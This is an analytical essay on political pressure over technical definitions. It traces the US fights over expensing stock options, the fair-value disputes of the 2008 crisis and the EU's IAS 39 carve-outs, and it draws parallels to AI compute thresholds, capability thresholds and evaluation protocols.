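# Political pressure on technical definitions: what accounting standards show about AI thresholds and evaluations

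## What technical definitions decide and who writes them

Many legal rules depend on a technical definition that states what to count, how to measure it, or where a category begins. An accounting standard defines which costs a company must subtract before it reports a profit. A law on artificial intelligence (AI) may define a "frontier" model by how much computation was used to train it. Specialists write most of these definitions and few other people read them, yet executive pay, bank regulation and legal duties depend on them. Someone who stands to lose from a rule can oppose it openly, but it is often easier to seek a change to the definition, because a small change can make the rule ineffective without altering its stated aim.

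Historians have traced pressure of this kind on accounting rules back to the 1940s. The record for AI covers only a few years.

### From a definition to a consequence

A company might have $100 million left after its ordinary costs in a year when it also gave its managers stock options worth $30 million. These options are rights to buy the company's shares later at a price fixed when they are granted. The company reports a pre-tax profit of $70 million if the accounting standard defines the grant as an expense, and $100 million if it doesn't. No cash moves in either case, and the managers hold the same options. But lenders and shareholders look at the reported profit, and bonus plans use it, so options seem free to the company when the standard doesn't count them as an expense.

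The European Accounting Association draws the same link between option rules and how companies pay their managers, and adds one from banking. Accounting rules determine the value of a bank's assets, which affects its regulatory capital, the cushion against losses that supervisors require. A looser rule about when to recognise losses therefore makes a bailout less likely, even though the loans are no better.

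In AI, the chain starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a typical language model, a common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8 trillion tokens comes to about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. With five per cent more data, this model would pass that threshold, and the developer would have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

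A model at 9.6 × 10^24 could therefore be subject to the duties or exempt from them depending on whether the count includes later fine-tuning or computation spent generating artificial training data. An expense affects every company that grants options, because each extra dollar of expense lowers profit by a dollar, but a threshold has no effect on a developer far below it. The hardest pressure will therefore probably come from developers who are close to the threshold or expect to be soon.

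### Who writes accounting rules

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets, has legal power over public companies' accounts. It has left most of the writing of accounting standards to private bodies. Robert Eccles and Kazbi Soonawalla, in a history for Board Agenda (2022), trace this arrangement to 1939, when the accountants' professional association appointed a committee to issue standards. The association replaced that committee with another in 1959. Both committees faced doubts about their independence from the profession, and in 1973 a new private organisation, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), took over.

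The SEC (2003) restated the terms in a policy statement after Congress rewrote the law on corporate reporting. The agency recognises the FASB's standards as "generally accepted", and companies that file accounts with it must follow them unless the SEC directs otherwise. It keeps the power to write its own standards but undertakes not to dictate the outcome of FASB projects, so long as the board's conclusions serve investor protection. That condition matters because the SEC decides whether the board has met it. The agency described its past refusals to accept a standard as rare. It still relies on the 2003 recognition, which it cited when reviewing the 2025 fee that supports the FASB.

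Most other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which come from a different private body, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). The IASB took over in 2001 from a committee that national accountancy bodies had founded in 1973. In 2002 the European Union decided to require IFRS for all its listed companies from 2005, which quickly gave the new board a large jurisdiction. The IFRS Foundation's *Use of IFRS Standards around the world* (2018) reports that 144 of 166 jurisdictions required the standards for all or most companies whose accounts the public relies on. The United States does not require its own companies to use them, though Becker, Daske and colleagues (2025), in *How Political Ideology Stalled SEC's IFRS Adoption*, note that foreign companies may use them there.

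The IASB has no legal power over any company. Its standards bind European firms only after the EU endorses them. *Accounting and Politics in Europe* (Walton, 2020) describes the process: an advisory group gives an opinion, a committee of member states votes, and the European Parliament and the Council of Ministers each consider the standard. Walton, an accounting academic who watched the process for years as editor of a trade journal, sees an opportunity for lobbying at nearly every stage. Because other bodies can refuse the rules that both boards write, a company that fails to persuade a board can take its case to the SEC, Congress or the EU.

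### How a draft becomes a standard

Both boards follow a fixed series of steps, which they call due process, to turn an idea into a binding rule. The central document is the exposure draft, which contains the full text of a proposed standard and the board's reasons for it. Anyone may respond with a comment letter, which the board publishes. The board then debates the proposal again in open meetings, revises it, votes, and publishes a "basis for conclusions" that explains which alternatives it rejected and why. Members who vote against the standard publish their dissents with it.

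Some differences between the boards' procedures matter for political pressure. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook* (2026), the IASB normally gives the public at least 120 days to comment. It can go below 30 days only in exceptional circumstances and with the consent of three-quarters of the foundation's trustees, and it can never skip the comment period. Issuing a standard takes nine votes on a board of fourteen, and an abstention counts as a vote against. Board members may meet privately on technical matters only in groups too small to block a ballot. The FASB's *Rules of Procedure* (2011) were more flexible. They set a comment period of about 60 days or longer for a major change and 25 or longer for a narrower one, and allowed under 15 in an emergency after consultation with the FASB's trustees. A simple majority of the board's seven members could issue a standard.

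The IFRS Foundation tells its boards to weigh comment letters by the strength of their analysis and evidence, so in principle a hundred copies of one complaint should count for little more than the first. The Foundation also acknowledges in its handbook that investors, for whom the standards exist, tend to write few letters, so the boards seek their views through surveys and meetings. Companies write without being prompted. Walton assumes that most respondents will reject any proposed change. Some fear that the market will revalue them although nothing in their business has changed, and others dread the cost of new software and retraining, so they have good reason to exaggerate. James Leisenring, who sat on both boards, used to say that respondents would predict the end of the world, and that the world would then absorb the change and carry on.

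Due process also affects how opponents try to stop a standard. Walton recalls that, for a time, they would claim that the IASB had broken its own procedure. The foundation responded with a written rule book and an oversight committee, and its staff now document that they took each step. Walton suspects that the heaviest lobbying comes earlier, over which subjects the board takes up. That stage has also become more open. *FASB Weighs Feedback on Future Rulemaking Priorities* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025) reported that in October 2025 the FASB was working through more than 100 letters about its future agenda.

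### Where comment ends and political lobbying begins

Much of this is ordinary technical argument, and a board that ignored it would write worse rules. The rest is political lobbying, which Stephen Zeff, a historian of accounting at Rice University, has studied for decades. His *Political Lobbying on Accounting Standards* (Zeff, 2025) collects 35 episodes since the 1940s from the United States, Britain and the international board. He defines political lobbying as action "to pressure the standard-setter not to issue a proposed standard", usually with "explicit or implied threats or intimidation". The pressure comes mostly from companies that prepare accounts, their trade associations, or governments. In recent decades, American critics of the FASB have increasingly turned to members of Congress.

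Under this definition, a threat distinguishes political lobbying from commenting. A software firm that sends the FASB data on what a new rule would cost is commenting. If the firm adds that its senator will introduce a bill to overrule the board, it is lobbying politically, even if every figure in the letter is correct.

The subject of the argument is a poorer guide. Zeff finds that political lobbying usually stems from alleged economic consequences, such as harm to young companies or a collapse in lending. Due process does not exclude such claims altogether. The FASB did commit itself to neutrality, meaning that accounts should report economic activity faithfully, without slanting it to influence anyone's behaviour. On that principle, "this will discourage firms from granting options" is no objection to an accurate number. But the FASB also promised to issue a standard only when its expected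 benefits exceeded its perceived costs, and the IASB may consider effects on financial stability where they are relevant. Compliance costs are therefore a proper topic for a letter, and some wider effects may be as well. Yen, Hirst and Hopkins, in *A Content Analysis of the Comprehensive Income Exposure Draft Comment Letters*, sorted the arguments in letters on one 1996 FASB proposal and needed a category for arguments about outcomes, separate from the theoretical ones.

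Zeff's wording covers only pressure to stop a standard, but governments and companies sometimes press a board to issue a rule they want or to relax an existing one. It makes sense to keep his test of threats or outside power and apply it to pressure in any direction.

*Accounting standard setting*, a theoretical study, models a company's choice between writing to the standard-setter and bringing in politicians. Political intervention reduces the standard-setter's legitimacy. It also has drawbacks for the company, because companies generally prefer private bodies to make the rules and because lobbying against disclosure may suggest that a firm has something to hide. Under some conditions, companies still bring in politicians.

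### The definitions that matter in AI

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, has called financial accounting "an obvious referent" for checking claims about AI systems. In accounting, as NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024) describes it, the FASB decides what the accounts must contain, a separate board under SEC oversight sets the rules for auditors, and independent auditors examine what management has reported. NTIA judged this arrangement relatively effective but noted that it has critics. AI has no single body equivalent to the FASB, and several kinds of author write its definitions.

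Legislatures set compute thresholds, the levels of training compute above which legal duties begin. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's law on frontier models. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts. They use it as a proxy for what worries them, a model's capabilities, but it predicts those only roughly.

A dangerous-capability threshold is based directly on what people worry a model could do. It states a level of ability at which a developer or regulator must act, such as the ability to give someone with basic scientific training substantial help in making a biological weapon. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written such thresholds into their own safety policies, and legislators have mostly let them set the levels. A count of operations can be off by some factor, but when a threshold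 relies on a word like "substantial", two honest experts can interpret it differently and disagree about whether a given model has crossed it.

To settle such a disagreement someone has to run a test, and the evaluation protocol sets the rules: the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts, whether its safeguards are on or off, the method of grading and the pass mark. These rules can decide the result. Suppose a model solves a certain hacking task one time in five. With a single attempt it will most likely fail, but with ten independent attempts the same model has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10). Testers also differ in elicitation, the effort they put into bringing out a model's full ability, and too little effort can make a capable model look harmless. Companies write protocols for their own models, while private evaluators and government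 test bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, write others.

One developer may therefore set the capability threshold, design the test and report the result. In accounting, the FASB, the company and its auditor divide these jobs. Zeff's definition of political lobbying is awkward to apply here because it requires a standard-setter to lobby, and a company that finds its own threshold inconvenient can rewrite it. The parallel with accounting is much closer for compute thresholds, because a legislature sets them and companies have to persuade it.

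### What kinds of evidence exist

Case histories are the oldest and richest source. Each reconstructs a single fight from letters, hearings, press reports and memoirs. They can show that a board changed course soon after a threat, but they cannot easily show that the threat caused the change. Walton thinks it "impossible to connect cause and effect in any clear and objective way" in this field. Many standard-setters will not talk on the record, and some give an interview and then refuse permission to use it. Case histories also over-represent public fights, because a board that quietly drops a project when it expects trouble may leave no evidence.

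Statistical studies compensate for the small number of cases by coding hundreds of comment letters, or politicians' votes and speeches, and looking for patterns. They measure only what is public, so they miss private meetings with board members. A final standard that matches what companies asked for also doesn't prove that pressure worked, because the companies may simply have had the better argument.

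Researchers can compare how well boards with different funding and appointment rules withstood pressure. But there are few such boards, and they differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of a single rule.

On the AI side, legislative records show exactly how a threshold changed from one draft to the next, but seldom whose objection changed it. In measurement studies, researchers run the same model under different protocols and report how far the score shifts. The results show how much pressure over the choice of protocol could change a score, but not whether it has. Evidence from observed practice consists of what companies and test bodies disclose about who tests which model and on what terms. It comes closest to showing who controls the tests, but the companies choose much of what to disclose. The rest is argument, including the argument from accounting. Reasoning about incentives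 can identify who would gain from bending a definition, but not how often anyone bends one.

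## Case history: the fight over expensing stock options, 1993–2005

The FASB tried twice to make American companies count employee stock options as an expense. It backed down in 1994 and succeeded in 2004, although much the same industries opposed it both times with much the same arguments.

### The old rule

From 1972, companies measured an option by its intrinsic value on the day of the grant, which was the market price of the share minus the price at which the employee could buy it. Most companies set the two prices equal, so the intrinsic value was zero and they reported no expense, even though the right to buy a share at today's price at any time in the next ten years is worth something. Defenders of the rule, according to the SEC Historical Society's *"Worthless" Stock Options*, argued that the company paid out no cash and that nobody could measure the value in practice. They also argued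 that earnings per share already reflected dilution, the reduction in each existing share's claim on profits when employees buy new shares.

The rule also favoured options without performance conditions. A company that made its options conditional on a sales target had to record an expense if the share price rose, while a company that attached no conditions recorded nothing. Dennis Beresford (1993), then the FASB's chairman, complained in a letter to Senator Joseph Lieberman that this discouraged companies from tying options to performance.

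*The FASB's conceptual framework and political support* (Mozes, 1998) traces the early attempts at reform. In 1982 a senior technical committee of the accountants' professional association urged the FASB to treat options as an expense, and the board took up the subject in 1984. By 1987 it favoured a "minimum value" method, which discounts the exercise price back to the grant date at the riskless interest rate and subtracts the result from the share price. The board reconsidered in 1988 after strong objections, including a fear that companies would grant fewer options. Some politicians supported expensing, and in 1991 Senator Carl Levin introduced a bill that would have forced companies to do it.

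### The retreat of 1994

The FASB announced its draft on 30 June 1993. It would require companies to estimate the value of options when they were granted and charge it against profit over the vesting period, the years an employee must stay before the options are theirs. The six largest accounting firms had already written a joint letter expressing concern, and Lieberman had introduced a bill the day before the announcement directing the SEC not to require or permit such an expense. The draft drew 1,786 comment letters, and the vast majority opposed any charge against profit. The technical committee that had asked for expensing in 1982 wrote to oppose it and recommended a footnote instead.

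The board's funding also came under pressure. Edward Markey (1994), who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for securities markets, told the SEC his staff had heard in early 1993 that some members of the foundation that financed the FASB were threatening to withdraw their funding if the board went ahead. This is second-hand evidence, but the reply Markey received makes it more believable. Nobody seems to have denied the threat, and he was assured that such threats had been made before and would not affect the board's solvency.

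In March 1994 employees in Silicon Valley rallied against what a memo for the event called "7 FASB Bureaucrats". That spring the Senate voted 88–9 for a resolution urging the board to drop the proposal. The resolution had no legal force, and Beresford later told the magazine CFO that he regarded it as a warning shot. Lieberman's legislation worried him more. The Accounting Standards Reform Act of 1994 would have required the SEC to ratify every new accounting standard. The FASB would have become an advisory body, and anyone who lost an argument there could have repeated it before the SEC's commissioners. This threat easily meets Zeff's test for political lobbying because it reached far beyond the rule in dispute.

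Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported the FASB, but he now advised it not to risk its future. In December 1994 the board gave up on requiring companies to expense options. In an unusual move, the SEC then filed its own comment letter, congratulating the board on "a balanced solution to the policy issues". Under the final standard of October 1995, companies could either record the expense or keep the old method and show in a footnote what their profit would have been with the expense included. Few companies recorded the expense. Two board members voted against the retreat. One of them, James Leisenring, later called it a mistake but said the board had had "no support from anyone".

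Levitt came to agree. In Frontline's *Arthur Levitt* (2002), an interview for an American documentary series, he called his advice "probably the single biggest mistake" of his years at the SEC. Hundreds of chief executives had come to his office to argue against the rule, and he had feared that Congress would pass a law ending independent standard-setting. In the SEC Historical Society's *Interview with Arthur Levitt* (2013), he said he no longer believed Congress would have taken over standard-setting. He also said he had given the advice partly because he had persuaded himself that the SEC had too many other issues to get stuck on a rule few people understood.

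Levitt's memory of the timing is a little off. He told Frontline that he gave the advice during the first four months of the "Gingrich Revolution", the Republican takeover of Congress. However, the new Congress first met in January 1995, a month after the FASB had backed down. The election result may well have frightened him, but the Senate resolution and Lieberman's bills came from the previous Congress, in which Democrats held both chambers. Levitt also blamed campaign contributions for the Senate vote, a claim that needs statistical evidence on votes and donations.

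### The second round

After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001, critics of the old rule could now argue that options that cost nothing on paper had encouraged executives to push up share prices by any available means. In 2002 the FASB said publicly that opposition in the 1990s had "directly threatened the existence of the FASB as an independent standard setter", according to Accounting Today's *Dickering Around with Stock Options*. That August the Investment Company Institute (2002), which represents mutual funds with some $4 trillion in American corporate securities, asked the board to make expensing compulsory. The FASB reopened the question in March 2003.

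California representatives David Dreier and Anna Eshoo introduced H.R. 1372 the same month. The bill would have required the SEC to spend three years studying the economic effects of broad-based option plans (those open to ordinary employees) and barred it from recognising any new FASB rule on options in the meantime. Dreier said options were a matter of public policy, not accounting. Eshoo said the FASB should keep its independence. FASB member Michael Crooch replied that stopping the board from issuing a better standard was "not very far from setting a standard".

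Richard Baker of Louisiana sponsored H.R. 3574, the *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (U.S. Congress, 2004), with Eshoo as the lead Democrat. It would have required a company to expense only the options of its chief executive and its four other best-paid officers, whereas the FASB's new draft of March 2004 covered options for all employees. The bill would have exempted very small companies, and newly public ones for three years. It would also have barred the SEC from recognising any FASB standard on expensing options until the Departments of Commerce and Labor had completed a study of the economic impact, due within a year. A final section declared that nothing in the Act limited the authority of a standard-setting body. That was formally true, because the FASB could still publish any standard it chose, but the SEC could not have made companies follow it.

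The House passed the bill on 20 July 2004 by 312 votes to 111.

### The arguments about cost

Beresford's 1993 letter remains the best statement of the case for expensing. He argued that a transaction has a cost whether or not the accounts show it, so a rule that leaves the cost out "only withholds information". Under Lieberman's first bill, a company that paid for building materials with options would include the options' value in the cost of the building, but if it paid the architect with options it would not, even though it needed both to construct the building. Beresford also cited the savings banks of the 1970s and 1980s, whose accounting regulators had loosened to preserve the industry. Many observers believed that this had delayed action and hidden the scale of the losses.

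The strongest argument against expensing was that ordinary employees would bear the consequences. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (2004), Eshoo said that 14.6 million American workers held options and that management held only about 15 per cent of the total. She argued that top executives, who negotiate their pay with the board of directors, would find some other way to collect it, so cuts to option grants would fall on everyone else. The House Committee on Financial Services' report on the bill, *Stock Option Accounting Reform Act* (2004), cited estimates that expensing would have lowered 2003 earnings by 8 per cent for companies in the S&P 500 and by 44 per cent for the 100 largest on the Nasdaq, where many technology firms are listed. It also noted that DaimlerChrysler and Deutsche Telekom had announced they would stop granting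 options after the IASB adopted its own expensing rule in February 2004.

So the prediction that companies would cut back had some basis. Beresford had never denied that standards change behaviour, but he objected to choosing a number because of the behaviour it would produce. Peter Clapman of TIAA-CREF, a large pension investor, said more bluntly that a form of pay that survives only under favourable accounting was never a very good one.

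Barney Frank, the senior Democrat on the House committee, identified a weakness in the economic consequences argument. Companies already disclosed the cost of options in a footnote, so deducting it from profit could deprive start-ups of capital only if investors ignored the footnote and then panicked when the same number reduced profit. Frank liked options and said that he would postpone the rule if he ran the FASB. But he voted to protect the board's independence, because "you cannot overrule a board once only".

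His point also applies to the supporters of expensing, however. If every investor reads the footnotes, expensing gives them no new information, and supporters had little reason to fight for it. Both sides' arguments depended on it mattering where the number appeared. Supporters of the rule had some evidence that it did. Cliff Stearns, a Republican opponent of the bill, recalled that a business school dean had spent three weeks on Enron's footnotes and could not understand them.

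### The doubts about valuation

The technology firms' better objection was that nobody knew the right amount to expense. Black–Scholes, the standard pricing formula, values options that traders can sell freely. Employees cannot sell theirs, lose them if they leave too early, and often exercise them well before they expire. Mozes cites evidence that executives exercise ten-year options after five or six years on average. The company must also estimate how much its share price will fluctuate. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, warned that these estimates would give managers a new way to manipulate earnings. Companies also could not reverse the expense if their share price later fell. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, complained that an option to buy at $40 still counted as valuable when the share traded at $18.

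The FASB had answers to much of this criticism. Companies would value options over the period they expected employees to hold them, instead of the full term, and would count only the options they expected to vest. Accountants already estimate pension costs and losses on bad loans. In its 1995 standard, the board added that zero was not "within the range of reasonable estimates" for most options.

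Mozes sees a deeper problem in choosing the valuation date. If options are an advance payment for work, the company should value them on the day of the grant, as the FASB proposed. If the company only promises to hand them over once the employee has done the work, the vesting date makes more sense. In his example, a batch of options that vest after three years is worth $150 after the first year, $300 after the second and $230 at vesting. With vesting-date valuation, the company would report expenses of $50, $150 and $30, a total that nobody could have known at the start. The FASB's general principles did not settle which reading was right, and Mozes thinks this is partly why they won the board so little political support. The technical dispute was real, but it was about which positive number to use and did little to justify an expense of zero.

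### What zero volatility would have done

H.R. 3574 removed the uncertainty by requiring any company that used a pricing model to assume that the share's volatility was zero, even though the bill defined fair value as the price a willing buyer and seller would agree on.

Take a five-year option to buy a share at $100 when the share trades at $100, with interest at 4 per cent and no dividends. Black–Scholes gives its price as

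C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T. Here S is the share price, K the exercise price, r the interest rate, T the time in years and σ the volatility, roughly the size of the share's typical yearly swing. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns d₁ and d₂ into numbers between 0 and 1. At 40 per cent volatility d₁ is 0.67 and d₂ is −0.22, so the price is 100 × 0.749 − 81.87 × 0.412, or about $41.

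At zero volatility, the share price in the model grows steadily at the interest rate, to about $122 after five years. The holder gains $22 at the end, which is worth about $18 today. An option holder profits from a large rise but doesn't have to buy if the price falls, unlike someone who borrowed to buy the shares. This protection accounts for the missing $23, and it is worth nothing at zero volatility because the price cannot fall.

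The error also grows with the volatility of the company's shares. At 60 per cent volatility the same option costs about $55, but under the bill it would still be expensed at $18. The firms with the most volatile shares, many of them in technology, would therefore have understated their expense the most. The FASB's abandoned minimum value method also gives exactly $18. The board had dropped that method in 1988 amid protests from companies that wanted no expense at all, and by 2004 those companies' allies in Congress were offering it as a compromise.

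The NCEO's *House Votes to Block Options Expensing; FASB Says Delay Possible* (2004), from a research group on employee ownership, called the clause a "sleeper provision". It noted that the top five executives generally held less than 20 per cent of the value of options in large public companies. Suppose a company grants options valued at $100 million assuming 40 per cent volatility, all on the terms above, and the top five receive 20 per cent. The bill would count only their $20 million of options and value them at about $9 million, so the other $91 million would not appear as an expense.

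Another clause would have softened this by requiring any standard the SEC recognised to make companies correct the executives' figure when the executives exercised their options, so that the total matched what they had gained. But that correction might have come years later, and it would not have applied to other employees' options.

### Why the rule survived

The bill died in the Senate. Richard Shelby, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, and the committee's senior Democrat both opposed it and refused to hold hearings. Eshoo had predicted in 2003 that if a bill had enough political support, the SEC's chairman would find it hard not to go along, as Levitt had. But William Donaldson, who now chaired the SEC, had publicly backed expensing since the spring of 2003, and he opposed the House bill.

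The FASB also had allies it had lacked in 1994. Large accounting firms had changed sides, and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Alan Greenspan, told Congress to stay out. Carlino's *Options debate rages on* counted about 750 companies that had chosen to expense options by the summer of 2004, which made it harder to argue that expensing would ruin companies. The IASB and the Canadian standard-setter had adopted similar rules. And since 2002 compulsory fees had funded the FASB, so companies could no longer threaten to stop contributing.

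The board held 60 public meetings on the project and read thousands of letters. Careful procedure probably helped, but it cannot explain the difference between the rounds, because the first draft also had a six-month comment period, a field test and public hearings.

The FASB issued the final rule on 16 December 2004, and the chief accountant of the SEC (2004) welcomed it the same day. Opponents did win some time in April 2005, when the SEC let companies wait to apply the rule until their first fiscal year beginning after 15 June.

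### What caused the two outcomes

Political pressure very probably changed the rule in the first round. Walton warns that nobody can clearly connect cause and effect in this field, but the evidence here is stronger than in most cases. The FASB wrote in the 1995 standard itself that the dispute had "threatened the future of accounting standard-setting", and that it still thought expensing would be better. It also made companies calculate the fair value of their options and disclose the effect in a footnote, which would be a strange requirement if the board had come to believe the number was meaningless.

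It is much less clear which pressure made the FASB drop the requirement. The Senate resolution, Lieberman's bills, the talk of withdrawing funding and the loss of the SEC's support all came within about two years. Levitt's advice came last, but he gave it out of fear of Congress, so its effect is hard to separate from that of congressional pressure.

Hostility in Congress cannot by itself explain why the two rounds ended differently. In 1994 a resolution with no legal force and some unpassed bills were enough to make the FASB retreat, while in 2004 the House passed a bill and the FASB went ahead. The responses of the SEC and the Senate Banking Committee fit the outcomes better. But the accounting firms, investors, foreign standard-setters and funding rules had all changed as well, and two rounds are too few to separate that many causes. The rounds also weren't independent, since by 2003 Levitt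 and Leisenring were both openly saying that the first retreat had been a mistake.

The FASB's victory may also have depended on powerful allies. Accounting Today's *FASB Caves in on Stock Options* argued that whichever groups have the most power at the time largely shape the standards, and cited the dramatic swing on stock options as evidence. The episode doesn't rule this out, since the FASB gave way when it stood almost alone and held firm with the support of the SEC, the Federal Reserve's chairman and most large investors.

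## Case history: fair value in the 2008–2009 crisis and Europe's carve-outs

During the financial crisis, a few years after companies had fought to keep the cost of stock options out of their profits, banks wanted to keep out losses on bonds that they still held and often did not plan to sell. Both the IASB and the FASB gave way within weeks. The IASB yielded to a threat that was believable because the EU had cut parts out of one of the IASB's standards in 2004.

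### How a fall in prices reaches profit and capital

Fair value is the price an asset would fetch in an orderly sale today, rather than what the bank paid for it. Banks use it for only some of their assets. Robert Herz, who chaired the FASB during the crisis, described the American categories at a March 2009 hearing, published as the House Committee on Financial Services' *Mark-to-Market Accounting* (2009).

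| How the bank holds the asset | Value on the balance sheet | Effect of a fall in market price |
|---|---|---|
| For trading | Fair value | Lowers profit at once |
| Available for sale | Fair value | Lowers "other comprehensive income", outside profit |
| Held to maturity | Cost | None |
| Loans held for investment | Cost, less an allowance for bad loans | None |

Other comprehensive income collects gains and losses that a company has not yet realised by selling. It changes the company's net worth but not its profit.

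If a bond's price had fallen below cost and the fall was "other than temporary", the bank had to subtract the whole fall from profit, even if it classified the bond as available for sale or held to maturity. The lower profit reduced the bank's regulatory capital. Kevin Bailey of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told the hearing that these write-downs were most banks' main issue with fair value.

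When trading in mortgage-backed securities nearly stopped in 2008, the few remaining sales were at very low prices. Critics of fair value feared a spiral in which a bank would write its bonds down to those prices, lose capital, and sell assets to repair its capital ratio. Those sales would push prices down again, and other banks would have to write down similar bonds. Liz Murrall, who represented British fund managers, described this spiral to the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008), but she blamed the link between the accounts and the capital rules. She wanted regulators to cut that link and leave the accounts alone. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, favoured reviewing accounting rules that might deepen a downturn, but he did not want to suspend fair value.

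Paul Kanjorski, the Pennsylvania Democrat who chaired the March hearing, cited the Federal Home Loan Bank of Atlanta. The bank expected to lose $44,000 in cash on three mortgage-backed securities, starting in about 15 years, but under the accounting rule it had to report a loss of $87.3 million.

Defenders of fair value thought the low prices contained information. Charles Cronin of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, told the Treasury Committee that buyers were demanding higher returns because borrowers had become less likely to repay. A bank that held a bond to maturity might still not get its money back. Herz pointed out that the standard already told companies to disregard forced sales, and to project a bond's cash flows if the bond had no active market. He complained that many used the price of the last trade anyway.

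The SEC's staff studied the banks that failed in 2008 and found that fair value did not appear to have played a meaningful role. Growing credit losses and doubts about asset quality explained the failures better. Fair value could still have made the crisis worse, because a bank can cut its lending or sell bonds cheaply without failing. But the rules limited the spiral. Loans made up the bulk of many banks' financial assets and stayed at cost, and regulators tried to exclude temporary falls in bond prices from capital. The spiral could therefore arise mainly from trading portfolios and other-than-temporary write-downs. Fair value may well have added to the pressure on banks with many mortgage securities, but the evidence that it caused banks to fail is weak.

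### What Europe cut out in 2004

The IASB's rules on these matters were in IAS 39, its standard on financial instruments. On 19 November 2004, six weeks before international standards became compulsory for European listed companies, the European Commission endorsed IAS 39 without two groups of provisions. Most member states and the European Parliament supported the cuts. The Commission's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2005), a set of questions and answers, gives the reasons.

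The European Central Bank and the bank supervisors on the Basel Committee objected to the "fair value option", which let a company choose to value any financial asset or liability at fair value and report the changes in profit. They worried especially about a company's own debt. When investors begin to doubt that a bank will repay its bonds, the bonds fall in value, and under the option the bank could report that fall as a gain. European company law already ruled this out, and in April 2004 the IASB had itself proposed to narrow the option. The Commission removed the option for liabilities only.

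Banks pressed for the carve-out from the hedge accounting rules. Customers can empty a current account at any time, but most leave money in it for years. Many European banks therefore treat these "core deposits" as long-term funding and use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. Hedge accounting lets a company report a gain or loss on a derivative together with the offsetting loss or gain on the item it hedges. IAS 39 did not allow this for a portfolio of core deposits, so gains and losses on the derivatives would have entered profit with nothing to offset them. Banks complained that this would make their profits artificially volatile and force them to make costly changes to their risk management.

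Stephen Haddrill, a former civil servant who led the British insurers' association in 2008, told the Treasury Committee that the pressure over IAS 39 had come from the French financial community. He said British officials had suspected that French banks feared what the standard would reveal about their funding. Haddrill offered no evidence for this suspicion, and the British government was on the opposing side of the dispute.

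The Commission held no public consultation on the cuts. It argued that nearly three years of technical discussion had produced no agreement and that the January deadline left no time. It asked its expert advisers, the European Financial Reporting Advisory Group (EFRAG), whether the cuts were workable, and described the result as "fully in line" with their comments. But EFRAG had written that its technical conclusions did not imply that it supported or opposed the carve-outs.

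The Commission also promised that the carve-outs were "exceptional and temporary" and would set no precedent. In 2005 the IASB narrowed the fair value option, and the Commission endorsed the new version. Accountancy Age's *Commission gives nod to IAS39* reported that the hedge accounting carve-out remained. Few banks used it. Russell Picot of HSBC said in 2008 that British banks followed the full standard, and the IFRS Foundation has said that fewer than two dozen of some 8,000 listed companies in Europe used the carve-out. It therefore changed few accounts, but it showed that the Commission would remove parts of a standard if enough banks and governments wanted it to.

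### The IASB's amendment of October 2008

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, European banks wanted to move bonds out of the trading category, where every fall in price lowered profit. American rules allowed such transfers in rare circumstances, but the international rules did not. On 7 October, in a statement that CFO quoted, European finance ministers called for American and European banks to be treated the same. Charlie McCreevy, the European commissioner responsible, said in a speech that he had legislation ready for another carve-out.

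David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee in November that the European Commission could remove words from a standard but not add them. If it had removed the restriction on transfers, banks could have moved bonds at the price they had originally paid and disclosed nothing. He said the IASB had hoped for at least a week to write a safer version but got only a few days, and that its trustees agreed to suspend due process. The board considered an eight-day consultation and decided against it, but asked American officials and the large accounting firms to check that the text matched American practice. It issued the amendment on Monday 13 October, and the Commission adopted it two days later in *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1004/2008* (2008).

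Tweedie called the Commission's move "a blunt threat to blow the organisation away". He had considered resigning, according to Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008), and he believed another carve-out would have wrecked the plan to bring American and international standards together.

The evidence that the threat changed the rule is unusually good, because a standard-setter seldom says so in public. Tweedie had a reason to stress the threat, since the committee's chairman had opened by putting the words "spineless" and "caved in" to him. But Murrall, who had watched the board's meeting as an observer, also said that the board had acted under great pressure from the EU.

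The IASB's *Reclassification of Financial Assets (Amendments to IAS 39 and IFRS 7)* (2008) presented the change as a step towards the American rules, but it went further in one respect by letting banks backdate the transfer to 1 July. Suppose a bond in the trading category was worth 100 on 1 July and 80 on 30 September. A bank that moved it as of 1 July kept it at 100, and the loss of 20 disappeared from its third-quarter profit. Banks chose after seeing the prices, so they could work out exactly which bonds to move. Tweedie admitted to the committee that the hurried transition rules contained a mistake, which he said "is what happens when you do not consult."

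Deutsche Bank reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million for that quarter. Without the transfers it would have reported a loss of several hundred million euros.

In *Reclassification of Financial Assets under IAS 39*, Fiechter (2011) examined the 2008 accounts of 219 European banks and found that about a third had used the option extensively. The average transfer was 3.9 per cent of total assets, which amounted to 131 per cent of the book value of equity because banks have so little equity relative to their assets. The banks that used the option avoided substantial losses and reported significantly higher returns.

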